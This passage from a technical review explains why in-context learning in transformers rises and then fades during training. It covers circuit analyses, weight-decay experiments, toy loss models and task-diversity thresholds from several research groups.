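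A network's width is the number of dimensions in the vectors it passes from layer to layer. To test whether wider networks keep ICL longer simply because they are better at it, Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only ICL could solve and on data that only in-weights learning (IWL) could solve. Extra width consistently helped IWL but not ICL. They infer that the two strategies compete for space in the network and that a wider network has more room for both.

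The researchers compared two datasets of 256,000 labeled images, one with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly on the dataset with more characters. Each character appears an eighth as often in that dataset, which slows memorization.

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory that fits this result. As *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) summarizes it, ICL is at first more accurate than memory for rare classes. Once the network has seen enough examples of a class, memory becomes more accurate, because ICL's lookup mechanism has limits that more data doesn't remove.

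With a Zipf exponent of 1, most characters are also rarer than in uniform data, and this exponent greatly delayed the peak in in-context learning. Stopping such a run early can leave a network with both abilities, as Chan and colleagues had found. With an exponent of 2, one character makes up about 61% of the data, which leaves little pressure to use the context.

To test whether the fade was specific to images, the researchers took the vectors that represent tokens in four sizes of LLaMA, Meta's language model, and grouped them into 3,200 classes of five tokens. One class contained "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and "Espagne". In-context learning never appeared with some starting weights, but it later faded in every run where it did appear. It peaked lower and declined faster than with the standard Omniglot dataset, perhaps partly because the LLaMA datasets had only half as many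 labeled items. The network still had to match items to labels rather than predict text, so the experiment gives little evidence about how language models behave in ordinary training.

### Penalizing large weights

Weight decay, also called L2 regularization, is a training penalty on large weights. Singh and colleagues implemented it by adding the sum of the squared weights to the loss:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

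Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Weight decay might be expected to affect the fading of ICL because it can promote "grokking", in which a network memorizes its training answers and much later switches to a general rule. When ICL fades, the network goes the other way, from a general solution to a memorized one.

As the researchers increased the penalty, ICL declined more slowly, and at moderate strengths it did not decline before training ended. In some of these runs, IWL rose and then fell instead. When the penalty strength $\lambda$ exceeded 0.0001, ICL faded again but IWL didn't develop either, which suggests that the penalty was too strong for the network to learn the task properly.

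The researchers conclude that in-context learning (ICL) needs smaller weights overall than in-weights learning (IWL). This is plausible, because IWL has to store a separate label for every character. But networks trained with moderate weight decay had little or no IWL, so weight decay preserved ICL at the expense of IWL.

The researchers then applied the penalty to one part of the network at a time. ICL still faded when they penalized only the attention layers. It lasted longer when they penalized only the MLP layers, which process each position separately, or only the encoder that turns images into vectors. The competing solution therefore seems to depend mainly on the MLP layers and the image encoder. Earlier research had also located stored facts in the MLP layers of language models.

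When Chen and colleagues enlarged the encoder and left the 12-layer transformer unchanged, accuracy on the ICL test fell from 84% to about 50%, while accuracy on the IWL test rose from 65% to 80%. They suggest that context helps a network less when the vector for a single image already contains enough information to identify the label.

The fade can, however, occur without an MLP or a trainable encoder. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced it in a network with two attention layers, no MLP layers and an image encoder trained beforehand on other pictures. Attention layers can evidently store a competing solution too, so the location that the penalty experiments found in the larger network need not hold for other networks.

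### Replications and exceptions

The small network in the 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues ended up with a hybrid strategy instead of ordinary IWL. The team calls it context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The weights contain the character's label, but the network picks it from the labels present in the context. When the correct label was missing from the context, the network was right only 0.08% of the time. When the correct label was present but attached to the wrong character, the network chose it over the other label in the context about 99% of the time. A test that removes the correct label from the context can therefore miss much of what has replaced ICL.

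The example drawings normally differ from the query drawing, even when they show the same character. When the researchers instead put the exact query image in the context in the same experiments, ICL no longer faded in the small network. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network like the one from 2023, although that run was too short for ICL to fade fully even with different drawings. The labels were still fixed, so memorizing them would have worked just as well. This supports the idea that ICL normally fades because its matches are imperfect. In the terms of the biological theory, an identical image removes a cost of learning.

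In another variant, ICL faded and then came back in a two-layer network with MLP layers, trained on 12,800 characters with five drawings each. The researchers therefore hesitate to say which strategy such networks would end up using. A decline in ICL by the end of a run doesn't show that the loss is permanent.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, reproduced the fade with artificial data. Each context contained 30 points on a sphere, labeled according to which of five hidden centers was closest. The researchers trained the network on a limited number of sets of centers, which it could memorize, and tested ICL with new centers. With two sets, the network memorized from the start. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, ICL appeared and then faded, and with 512 or 2,048 it lasted longer. In the run with 16 sets, accuracy on those sets kept improving while accuracy on new ones fell.

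That paper compares standard (softmax) attention, where the shares add up to 1, with linear attention, which uses the raw comparison scores. Dragutinović and colleagues demonstrated the fade only with softmax attention followed by an MLP. Turnbull and Simon point out that, in the related task of linear regression, models with linear attention can't represent the memorized solution, so they can't switch to it. Mathematical analyses often use linear attention because it is simpler, but those that do can't explain why in-context learning fades.

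The number of tasks had a similar effect in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). Transformers trained on few different tasks memorized them immediately. Those trained on a moderate number did well on new tasks at first and later got worse. Those trained on many often still did well on new tasks when training ended. Some of these last runs may have been too short to show the fade, since a larger number of characters also slows it.

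In-context learning can also be transient in models other than transformers. Turnbull and Simon trained kernel machines on linear relationships and varied the number of training contexts rather than the number of steps. Their theory predicts that with more contexts, the error on new relationships falls and then rises as the machine memorizes the training relationships. The theory matched experiments with up to 50,000 contexts. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar result for a simplified model of text about different topics. The in-context solution appears once there is enough training data and lasts until there is enough for a solution specialized to the training topics.

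### Keeping both abilities

In 2023, Singh and colleagues knew of only one effective way to keep both in-context learning and in-weights learning: stopping training at the right moment. That requires testing for in-context learning during training, because the loss can't be used to tell when in-context learning starts to decline. The looped transformer that Kapl and colleagues tested did not solve the problem, because it kept in-context learning but weakened in-weights learning.

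Chen and colleagues tried changing how the network represents its input. They found that networks with strong IWL represented a query mainly according to which character it showed, while networks with strong ICL represented it according to the label that the character had in the context. Since an ordinary transformer mixes both kinds of information in the same vectors, they designed a network called CoQE that keeps them apart:

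1. An image encoder turns each image into a vector without using the context.
2. A transformer reads the labeled examples and produces a vector for each label in the context.
3. The network also stores a fixed vector for every label. If a label appears in the context, the vector from step 2 replaces the stored one.
4. The score for each label is the inner product of its vector and the vector of the query image.

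The network can therefore use its stored vectors when the context doesn't help and vectors from the context when it does. Even with this separation, the predictions made with the context vectors grew more like those made with the stored vectors during training, and accuracy on the ICL test fell to 55%. The researchers prevented this by adding random noise to the scores in training. ICL accuracy then reached 91%, while IWL accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 89%. Adding still more noise lowered both accuracies.

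They compared CoQE with an ordinary 12-layer transformer and with two earlier remedies applied to that transformer, weight decay and temporary forgetting. Temporary forgetting, from *Dual Process Learning* (2024), discards some learned weights during training. The table gives average accuracy over five mixtures of training data after 100,000 steps.

| Network | ICL | IWL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 64.4% | 47.3% |
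| With weight decay | 63.2% | 53.2% |
| With temporary forgetting | 50.5% | 39.7% |
| CoQE | 88.7% | 79.2% |

CoQE's larger image encoder doesn't explain its advantage over the ordinary transformer in the table. An ordinary transformer with the larger encoder averaged 50.4% on the ICL test and 64.9% on the IWL test.

The results don't show that CoQE keeps both abilities over long training runs. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 500 times as many steps, and their standard setup had not reached its ICL peak after 500,000 steps. CoQE's ICL accuracy fell between 10,000 and 30,000 steps before it recovered. The short runs also put weight decay at a disadvantage, since Chen and colleagues note that it may take around ten million steps to have an effect. Their design needs an input that divides cleanly into examples and a query, and their theory covers only tasks whose answer is a single value.

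## The circuits behind the rise and fall of in-context learning

The long training runs of 2023 showed that in-context learning (ICL) can fade, but not why a network learns it at all if another strategy later takes over. In 2025, Singh and colleagues looked for an explanation in their small transformer, which has two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each layer contains eight attention heads, separate attention operations that run in parallel.

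Every training sequence consists of two labeled drawings and a query, which shows the same character as one of the two, usually in a different drawing. There are 12,800 characters, and their labels stay fixed, as in the earlier experiments.

### Four tests

Suppose that during training, character A has the label 7, B has 12 and C has 30. The table shows how three strategies would answer when the query is a drawing of A. One of them, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), is a hybrid that picks a remembered label from those in the context.

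| Sequence | Examples in the context | ICL | CIWL | Pure in-weights learning (IWL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A with 7, B with 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| ICL test | A with 0, B with 1 | 0 | Guess | Guess |
| IWL test | B with 12, C with 30 | 12 or 30 | 12 or 30 | 7 |
| CIWL test | B with 7, C with 30 | Guess | 7 | 7 |
| Flip test | A with 12, B with 7 | 12 | 7 | 7 |

For the IWL test, the researchers consider all 12,800 labels. For the other three, they compare only the network's scores for the two labels in the context, so guessing is right half the time. A network using pure IWL would also pass the CIWL test, so identifying the hybrid requires both the IWL and CIWL tests.

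ICL came first, and at that stage the network mostly gave the label from the context on the Flip test. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it had both abilities, and its Flip test answers shifted toward the remembered label. By the end, it nearly always gave the remembered label. It scored 98.7% on the CIWL test but close to zero on the IWL test, so pure recall had not replaced ICL.

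The network has a trace of pure recall. When the researchers turned off all the attention heads, leaving only the direct path from input to output, it still ranked the correct label above the other label in the context 62% of the time. But when they removed the direct path and kept the heads, accuracy fell by only two percentage points.

### One layer changes and the other stays

At the end of training, the heads in the second layer direct about 80% of their attention from the query to the correct label, regardless of which drawing comes before it, and copy that label into the prediction. To check that this attention causes the answer, the researchers manually set how each head, one at a time, divided its attention between the two labels. The more attention the correct label received, the more often the network chose it.

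Removing the first layer's direct contribution to the prediction lowered accuracy on the CIWL test only from 98.7% to 98.5%. But the second layer depends heavily on the first layer's output at each position. Accuracy dropped to 57.5% when the second layer could no longer use this output to determine where it attended, and to 59.3% when it could no longer copy it. This dependence is odd, because a network with a single attention layer can learn CIWL just as well.

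The earlier ICL phase explains this. During that phase, the network used an induction head, which needs both layers. In the transition from ICL to CIWL, the second layer changed little, but the heads in the first layer changed what they attended to. At a label's position, they had attended to the drawing just before it, and they now attended to the label itself.

Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer then turns each label into something like a typical image of its character. The second layer could still match the query with an image, which would now come from the weights instead of the context. They could not verify this directly, but it would explain how one matching mechanism can support both strategies.

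Two experiments with saved copies of the network support the division between the layers. In one, the researchers replaced the second layer in every copy with the one from the end of training. ICL still rose and fell almost exactly as before, except at the very beginning. In the other, they combined the first layer from one moment in training with later versions of the second layer. The combined network still behaved as the original had at that moment, even though the original went on to change.

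### Why in-context learning appears at all

ICL was easier to learn when the network could also use CIWL. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on contexts in which the labels changed every time, so that only ICL could work, learning stalled for a long time. (Kapl and colleagues found that larger transformers do learn from such data.) ICL appeared quickly when the researchers copied in the second layer as it was at the end of the standard run and kept it fixed.

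That second layer had been through an ICL phase, which might have left something useful in it. The researchers therefore trained another network on sequences that only CIWL could solve and copied its second layer at different points in training. Copies made after about 10 million to 32 million sequences enabled ICL. Earlier copies had not yet developed the necessary parts, and later ones had probably become too specialized for CIWL.

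The order in which a network learns the two strategies also matters. When a network switched to the standard data after only beginning to learn CIWL, ICL appeared and then faded, but it never appeared if CIWL had fully formed before the switch. This may explain why ICL failed to develop in this small network with 1,600 characters and five drawings of each, since CIWL may form too quickly with so few drawings to memorize.

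Singh and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. The first was that ICL is a necessary step on the way to CIWL. When they prevented the first layer from attending to the previous position, CIWL developed at about the usual time without ICL. The second was that the network happens to start out with most of an ICL circuit. When they retrained it from the same starting weights without the three first-layer heads that ICL had relied on, ICL appeared only slightly later.

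The strategies therefore help each other by sharing the second layer but compete for the first, which the researchers call "coopetition". In this network, the slow development of a strategy that stores labels in the weights makes it easier to learn from the context. This is the reverse of the Baldwin effect in Hinton and Nowlan's model, where learning makes it easier for the inborn combination to evolve.

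### A toy model of the race

Singh and colleagues condensed this account into a loss function for four vectors. Vector $\mathbf{a}$ stands for the first-layer part of ICL, $\mathbf{d}$ for the first-layer part of CIWL, and $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ for the second-layer parts that both use. The product $S = \mathbf{b}\otimes\mathbf{c}$ is the shared part, and a subscript 0 marks the correct values, which gradient descent has to find:

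$$L = (E_{\text{ICL}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{CIWL}} + \kappa\,\lVert \mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{d}\rVert^2$$

$$E_{\text{ICL}} = \lVert \mathbf{a}_0\otimes S_0 - \mathbf{a}\otimes S\rVert^2$$

$$E_{\text{CIWL}} = \lVert \mathbf{d}_0\otimes S_0 - \mathbf{d}\otimes S\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and the squared double bars mean summing the squares of the results. If any vector in a product is zero, the whole product is zero, just as a circuit fails when one of its parts is missing.

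The first term multiplies the errors of the two strategies, so either strategy can reduce the loss by itself. The constant $\mu$ puts ICL at a disadvantage, because even perfect ICL leaves some loss as long as CIWL has an error. The last term penalizes the network for having both first-layer parts at once, so the two parts compete, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly.

In the published simulation, $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ have 20 entries each, $\mathbf{d}$ has 160, and both constants are 0.1. CIWL is slower to learn because $\mathbf{d}$ is larger. The table gives the loss in four simple cases, on a scale where a missing strategy has an error of 1.

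| What the network has learned | First term | Competition | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 1.1 × 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| ICL only | 0.1 × 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.1 × 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIWL only | 1.1 × 0 | 0 | 0 |

ICL comes first because the network learns it faster and it removes most of the loss. CIWL can still reduce the loss a little. If $\mathbf{d}$ grows to half its correct value while ICL stays perfect, the loss falls from 0.1 to 0.05. But as $\mathbf{d}$ grows, the competition term reduces $\mathbf{a}$, which weakens ICL and increases the benefit of completing CIWL. Without the competition term, the network could learn CIWL and keep ICL.

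The simulation reproduced the rise and fall of ICL. In the simulation, CIWL also worsened briefly when ICL was almost complete, which the researchers had not deliberately built in. They then re-examined the transformer's loss on the CIWL test and found a similar dip in performance. This match makes the toy model more credible than the fade alone would, because the researchers chose their assumptions about the speeds, the handicap and the competition to produce the fade.

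### Making in-context learning last

If $\mu$ is 0, perfect ICL brings the loss to zero, so CIWL cannot reduce it further. In simulations of this case, ICL became dominant and stayed dominant. The researchers then needed training data that would remove ICL's handicap in a real network.

They suspected that it came from differences between drawings. ICL has to match the query with whichever drawing is in the context, whereas CIWL matches it with a label that never changes. So they ran the experiment with identical images, and ICL no longer faded. On the Flip test, the small network ended up consistently choosing the label from the context.

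This is the strongest evidence for the account, because the toy model predicted the outcome of an experiment that the researchers had not yet run. But the model predicted only that ICL would last without its handicap. The researchers used their understanding of the circuits to work out that identical images would remove it.

### A race between separate circuits

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) also explains the outcome by how fast different solutions form, but in its model the solutions share no parts. The network has one attention layer followed by an MLP. The context contains 100 random items, each with one of two labels, and the query is an exact copy of one of the items. Each item shares a position with its label, so the network needs no earlier layer to connect the two.

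In a simplified version, attention performs ICL, the MLP memorizes labels, and the network adds their scores. Two numbers describe the attention: $\beta$, how sharply it focuses on the matching item, and $w$, how strongly it copies the label. Early in training they change as follows:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - k w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

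$N$ is the number of items in the context, $k$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. $\varepsilon$ starts at about one half and falls as the MLP memorizes the labels, so each label the MLP learns slows the development of ICL. If the MLP finishes memorizing before ICL develops, ICL never appears.

The time ICL takes to appear is proportional to the context length $N$. In separate experiments, Nguyen and Reddy found that the time the MLP needs to memorize $K$ items grows roughly as $K^{0.7}$. The number of items above which ICL appears before the MLP can memorize them should therefore grow as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$, so doubling the context length should multiply that number by about 2.7. The exponent measured in the full network was 1.41.

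With 100 items in the context, the switch from memorization to ICL came at about 10,000 items in the training set. Near this point, some runs learned ICL early and others never did, depending on their random starting weights. The MLP could still have memorized all the items, so ICL emerged because the network learned it faster.

Nguyen and Reddy's network shows no sign of the help that Singh and colleagues found. The design may explain this, since attention and the MLP have little to share when a single attention layer is enough for ICL. Their task also can't distinguish pure recall from CIWL, because with only two labels and 100 items, both labels are almost always in the context.

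### Which weights the penalty falls on

In the simplified model, ICL fades only if there is weight decay on the attention. After ICL has appeared, the loss is approximately

$$L \approx G\,e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2} w^2$$

where $G$ measures how much the MLP still has to memorize and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. $G$ starts near 1 and falls toward 0. Without a penalty, a larger $w$ always reduces the loss a little, so ICL keeps getting stronger, though ever more slowly. With a penalty, $w$ settles where the two effects balance, which is where $w e^{w} = G/\lambda$. The table shows this balance for $\lambda = 0.001$, along with the probability that attention alone would give to the correct label of a new item.

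| Left to memorize, $G$ | Strength of copying, $w$ | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 64% |

This can take a very long time. While $w$ is 5.2, ICL answers almost every query, which reduces the signal for memorizing labels to about 1/190 of what it would otherwise be. In experiments with the full network, a stronger penalty on attention made ICL fade sooner, and a very strong one kept it from appearing.

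Weight decay protects ICL when it penalizes the weights that store memorized answers, and makes ICL fade faster when it penalizes the weights that perform ICL. This reconciles the result above with the 2023 experiments, in which weight decay preserved ICL. There, ICL lasted longer when Singh and colleagues penalized the MLP layers or the image encoder, but still faded when they penalized only attention. When the penalty covers the whole network, the result depends on which solution needs larger weights, which in 2023 was apparently the memorized one. Nguyen and Reddy caution that larger networks are harder to divide into these two sets of weights, because the output of attention may pass through an MLP before it affects the prediction. A penalty on the MLP could then slow both solutions.

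In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to infer linear relationships from examples until ICL had faded. They then edited the weights of one component at a time, keeping only the directions in which a small change affects the network's output most. Editing an MLP layer this way made the network worse at the relationships it had memorized but better at new ones, and recovered about half of what ICL had lost since its peak. Every such edit to the attention layer of the same block made the network worse. The relationships memorized in the MLP had evidently been suppressing ICL, which the network could still partly do.

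In the small network from 2025, however, both strategies use the attention layers, so a penalty on attention would affect both. Researchers can predict the effect of weight decay only if they know which weights each strategy uses in the network they are studying.

One remaining difference is that ICL faded even without weight decay in the 2023 experiments, but doesn't in Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model. The matched-image experiment suggests this is because Nguyen and Reddy always put an exact copy of the query in the context, so looking up its label involves no imperfect match. ICL then fades only if something else puts it at a disadvantage, such as a penalty on the weights it needs. In the terms of the biological theory, an imperfect match resembles the mistakes an animal makes by relying on experience, and weight decay resembles the burden of maintaining its ability to learn. Either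 can be enough to make ICL fade once the network has memorized the answers.

### Different circuits for a different task

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found another division of labor between the layers. They trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains with ten symbols. To predict the next symbol, a network can count what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, which also works for chains it wasn't trained on. It can also identify which training chain produced the sequence and use the probabilities it memorized for that chain.

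An induction head does the counting, while a circuit that the researchers call a task recognition head handles the memorized chains. In this second circuit, the first layer encodes each pair of neighboring symbols, the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence, and the last MLP turns the average into a prediction. When the researchers replaced this average with one from a sequence produced by another chain, the network's predictions followed that other chain. As in CIWL, the network stores the answers in its weights but still needs the context to select one.

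Here the first attention layer attends to the previous symbol in both circuits, while the second changes from matching particular symbols to averaging over all of them. Singh and colleagues saw these roles swapped between the layers. The two strategies therefore share parts in a second setting too, but which layer they share depends on the task and the network.

The outcome also depends on the number of training chains:

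- With fewer than about 94, the network memorizes them before an induction head can form.
- Between 94 and roughly 7,000, an induction head forms, and the network later switches to the memorized chains.
- Above roughly 7,000, the induction head should last indefinitely.

The lower limit depends on how quickly the network learns the induction head relative to how quickly it memorizes the chains. When Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of the induction head, the limit about doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain, the limit rose tenfold. Both results agree with Nguyen and Reddy's theory.

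The upper limit seems to come from the network's capacity. In a reduced model of the task recognition head, removing one layer from the MLP that produces the predictions lowered the limit by a factor of ten. No run can show that ICL lasts forever, so the researchers estimated the limit from how much longer the switch took as the number of chains grew. A second method, based on the share of chains the network memorized, gave a limit nearer 5,000. Races and limited capacity can therefore both matter in the same network, at different numbers of chains.

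Turnbull and Simon propose an explanation of the fade that does not require two competing circuits. In their analysis of linear relationships, the memorized solution is a sum of simple and complicated terms. Partway through training, a model that has fitted only the simple terms is close to the solution that works for new relationships. It does well on them for a while, then gets worse as it fits the complicated terms. A rise and fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence for competing circuits. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that intervene inside the network, such as exchanging layers between saved copies. The two explanations may be compatible, because Turnbull and Simon describe which function a model computes at each stage, and a transformer could still use different circuits to compute it.

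## Why simple solutions come first: task diversity, loss and complexity

Circuits can explain how a network switches from a general strategy to a memorized one, but it is less clear why training produces the general strategy at all when memorizing would give a lower loss. This is easier to study with a task for which researchers can calculate the best possible version of each strategy. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses linear regression, in which the model has to infer a linear relationship from examples.

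### The two best predictors

In the main experiments, a task is a list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{w}$. Each input $\mathbf{x}$ is another list of eight numbers, and its label $y$ is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ plus random noise. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The transformer receives a sequence of 16 input-label pairs from one task, and predicts each label from its input and the pairs before it.

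The researchers drew a fixed set of $M$ training tasks from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and tested the model on new tasks from the same distribution. The number $M$ is the task diversity. Every training sequence has new inputs and new noise, so the model can memorize the tasks but not the sequences.

The memorizing predictor is the best predictor for someone who assumes that every context comes from a task seen in training. It estimates the task as

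$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i}, \qquad q_i = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\right)$$

where $\mathbf{w}^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th training task and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. In plain terms, the predictor checks how well each stored task fits the examples and averages the stored tasks, with far more weight on those that fit well.

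The generalizing predictor is the best predictor for someone who assumes that each task is a fresh draw from the underlying distribution:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{gen}} = \Big(\sum_j \mathbf{x}_j\mathbf{x}_j^{\top} + \sigma^2 I\Big)^{-1}\sum_j y_j\,\mathbf{x}_j$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, which finds the relationship that fits the examples best and shrinks it slightly toward zero to allow for noise. The training tasks don't appear in the formula.

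If each task has one number instead of eight, that number is a slope. Suppose the training tasks have slopes of 1 and −1 and the noise variance is 0.25. A new task has a slope of 0.3, and its examples have inputs of 1 and 2 with labels of 0.3 and 0.6. The memorizing predictor estimates a slope of 1.00, because 1 fits the examples much better than −1. The generalizing predictor estimates 1.5/5.25, or 0.29. If the labels are instead 1 and 2, from the training task with a slope of 1, the memorizing predictor again estimates 1.00 and the generalizing predictor estimates 0.95. So the memorizing predictor is better on the training tasks but can be badly wrong on a new one.

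In this setting, a model that memorizes still needs the context to identify the task, much as the water flea needs a cue to grow its armor.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer for 500,000 steps, with 256 sequences per step. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed almost exactly like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward the generalizing predictor and did much better on new tasks than the memorizing predictor would have, but its training loss was higher than it could have been.

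The researchers then gave the model more sequences from the same tasks, either by enlarging the batches or by doubling the number of steps. This extra practice favored memorizing the tasks, as might be expected, up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, but above that it made the model more like the generalizing predictor. Even with 32,768 tasks, the standard run contained about 3,900 sequences from each, so the model wasn't short of practice on individual tasks.

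At the threshold, the memorizing predictor was still much worse than the other predictor on new tasks. This counts against the explanation that there were enough training tasks to cover the range of possible tasks, making the two predictors nearly the same. The researchers also tested whether the model remembered the training tasks only vaguely. They replaced each stored task in the memorizing predictor with a blurred cloud around it and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor.

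The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 dimensions to about 66,000 with 32. This increase is modest compared with the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space, which is exponential in the number of dimensions. Weight decay lowered the threshold, so the model generalized with fewer tasks, but its predictions became less accurate.

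To test whether the model just needed more time to memorize so many tasks, the researchers trained a smaller, four-layer transformer for up to two million steps. Its threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. With up to 1,024 tasks, the model first approached the generalizing predictor and then moved away from it. The time to this turning point grew with the number of tasks $M$, roughly in proportion to $M^{0.47}$, so four times as many tasks about doubled it. With more than 1,024 tasks, the model was still approaching the generalizing predictor when training ended, although by the same trend it should have turned away before then.

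This break in the trend is evidence that something other than slow memorization is involved. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't conclusive, because the runs were finite and the learning rate, which sets the step size, fell toward the end. A model that takes smaller and smaller steps may stop changing before it reaches the solution it was approaching.

### Evidence against simplicity

Training rewards the model only for its predictions on the training tasks, and the memorizing predictor is by definition the best possible on those tasks. Even if the model lacks the capacity to memorize, it isn't clear why it should settle on the one imperfect solution that works for new tasks. Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference based on the training tasks can't fully explain what the model does.

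*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* proposes that the model's behavior is Bayesian after all, once a preference for simple solutions is taken into account. The theory treats training as a contest between two hypotheses. The general solution starts ahead because it is simpler, and the memorized solution gains ground because it predicts the training data better. At any moment, the model's prediction is a weighted average:

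$$h = p\,h_{\text{mem}} + (1-p)\,h_{\text{gen}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

The weight $p$ of the memorizing predictor depends on the log odds in its favor:

$$\eta = \gamma\,N^{1-\nu}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

$N$ is the number of training steps. $\Delta L$ is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. $\Delta K$ is the penalty for the extra complexity of memorizing, and $\gamma$ is a constant.

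The loss exponent $\nu$ reflects how networks make less and less progress per step. The gap between a network's loss and its final value typically shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\nu}$. Adding up these gaps over $N$ steps gives a total amount of evidence that grows as $N^{1-\nu}$. If $\nu$ is 0.5, a hundred times as many steps provide only ten times as much evidence.

To estimate complexity, the researchers put each predictor's code and any data it needs in a file, compressed the file with four standard programs, and used the smallest compressed size. The memorizing predictor's file has to contain every training task, so it grows with task diversity, while the generalizing predictor's file does not. The penalty is proportional to the difference between the two compressed sizes, each raised to a power $\omega$ that adjusts for how strongly a particular network favors simplicity.

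The next table shows how the balance shifts in an invented case, where $\nu$ is 0.5, the penalty $\Delta K$ is 4 and $\gamma\,\Delta L$ is 0.04.

| Training steps | Evidence for memorizing | Log odds, $\eta$ | Weight of the memorizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | −3.6 | 3% |
| 2,500 | 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 22,500 | 6 | 2 | 88% |
| 40,000 | 8 | 4 | 98% |

The time to transience, $N^*$, is the point at which the two predictors have equal weight. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives $\gamma N^{1-\nu}\Delta L = \Delta K$, and therefore

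$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\nu}}$$

With a loss exponent of 0.5, the power is 2, so doubling the ratio of complexity to loss advantage quadruples the time. In the example, raising the penalty from 4 to 8 moves the crossover from 10,000 steps to 40,000.

Adding tasks increases this ratio because it makes the memorized solution more complex and reduces its loss advantage, since a larger set of training tasks more closely resembles the underlying distribution. Suppose that doubling the number of tasks raises the complexity penalty by half and cuts the loss advantage by a quarter. The ratio then doubles, and the time to the crossover quadruples. With enough tasks, the crossover comes too late for an ordinary training run to reach, which looks like a threshold in the number of tasks. With very few tasks, the penalty is small and the loss advantage is large,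 so the model memorizes almost immediately.

Like the fixity and reliability rule, the formula weighs an advantage against a penalty. However, it penalizes the stored solution, whereas the biological rule penalizes learning. Dridi and Lehmann's model is closer to the formula in this respect, because every inborn response in it takes up memory. In the formula, the advantage of memorizing grows during training while the penalty stays the same, so longer training favors the stored solution.

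### How well the formula fits

The researchers compared the formula with transformers trained on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They used three settings: regression, classification with noisy items, and drawing balls from urns. In the urn setting, the model predicts the type of the next ball from a sequence of balls drawn from one urn. The memorizing predictor infers which training urn the balls probably came from, while the generalizing predictor counts the balls of each type and adds one to every count.

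For each configuration of the network and task, the researchers fitted only three free parameters, $\nu$, $\omega$ and $\gamma$, and used the same values across 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks, at many points during training. They fitted the parameters to 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity, and kept the rest for checking. In regression, the formula accounted for about 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on average (R² = 0.97). In classification, its predictions matched the transformers' 92% of the time on average. Removing any one of the parameters made the fit worse.

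These are strong results for a theory that doesn't use the model's weights. But they apply only to contexts from the training tasks, and they exclude the earliest part of training, when the model resembles neither predictor. The complexity estimate is also crude, because a short program isn't necessarily easy for a transformer to implement. In three of the classification configurations, the researchers had to multiply the estimated size of the generalizing predictor's code by five to get a good fit.

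The formula also predicts that the time to transience grows faster than the number of tasks, and experiments with urns confirmed this. The turning point in regression grew only as $M^{0.47}$, but both results can hold because they come from different tasks and measure different moments in training. The turning point is when the model is closest to the generalizing predictor. The time to transience is measured at the crossover, which can come much later, when the model is equally close to the generalizing and memorizing predictors.

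### Can general solutions last?

Raventós and colleagues found that, above the threshold, more training only brought the model closer to the generalizing predictor. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* disputes this, on the grounds that the model may be approaching the memorizing predictor even faster. It measures relative distance:

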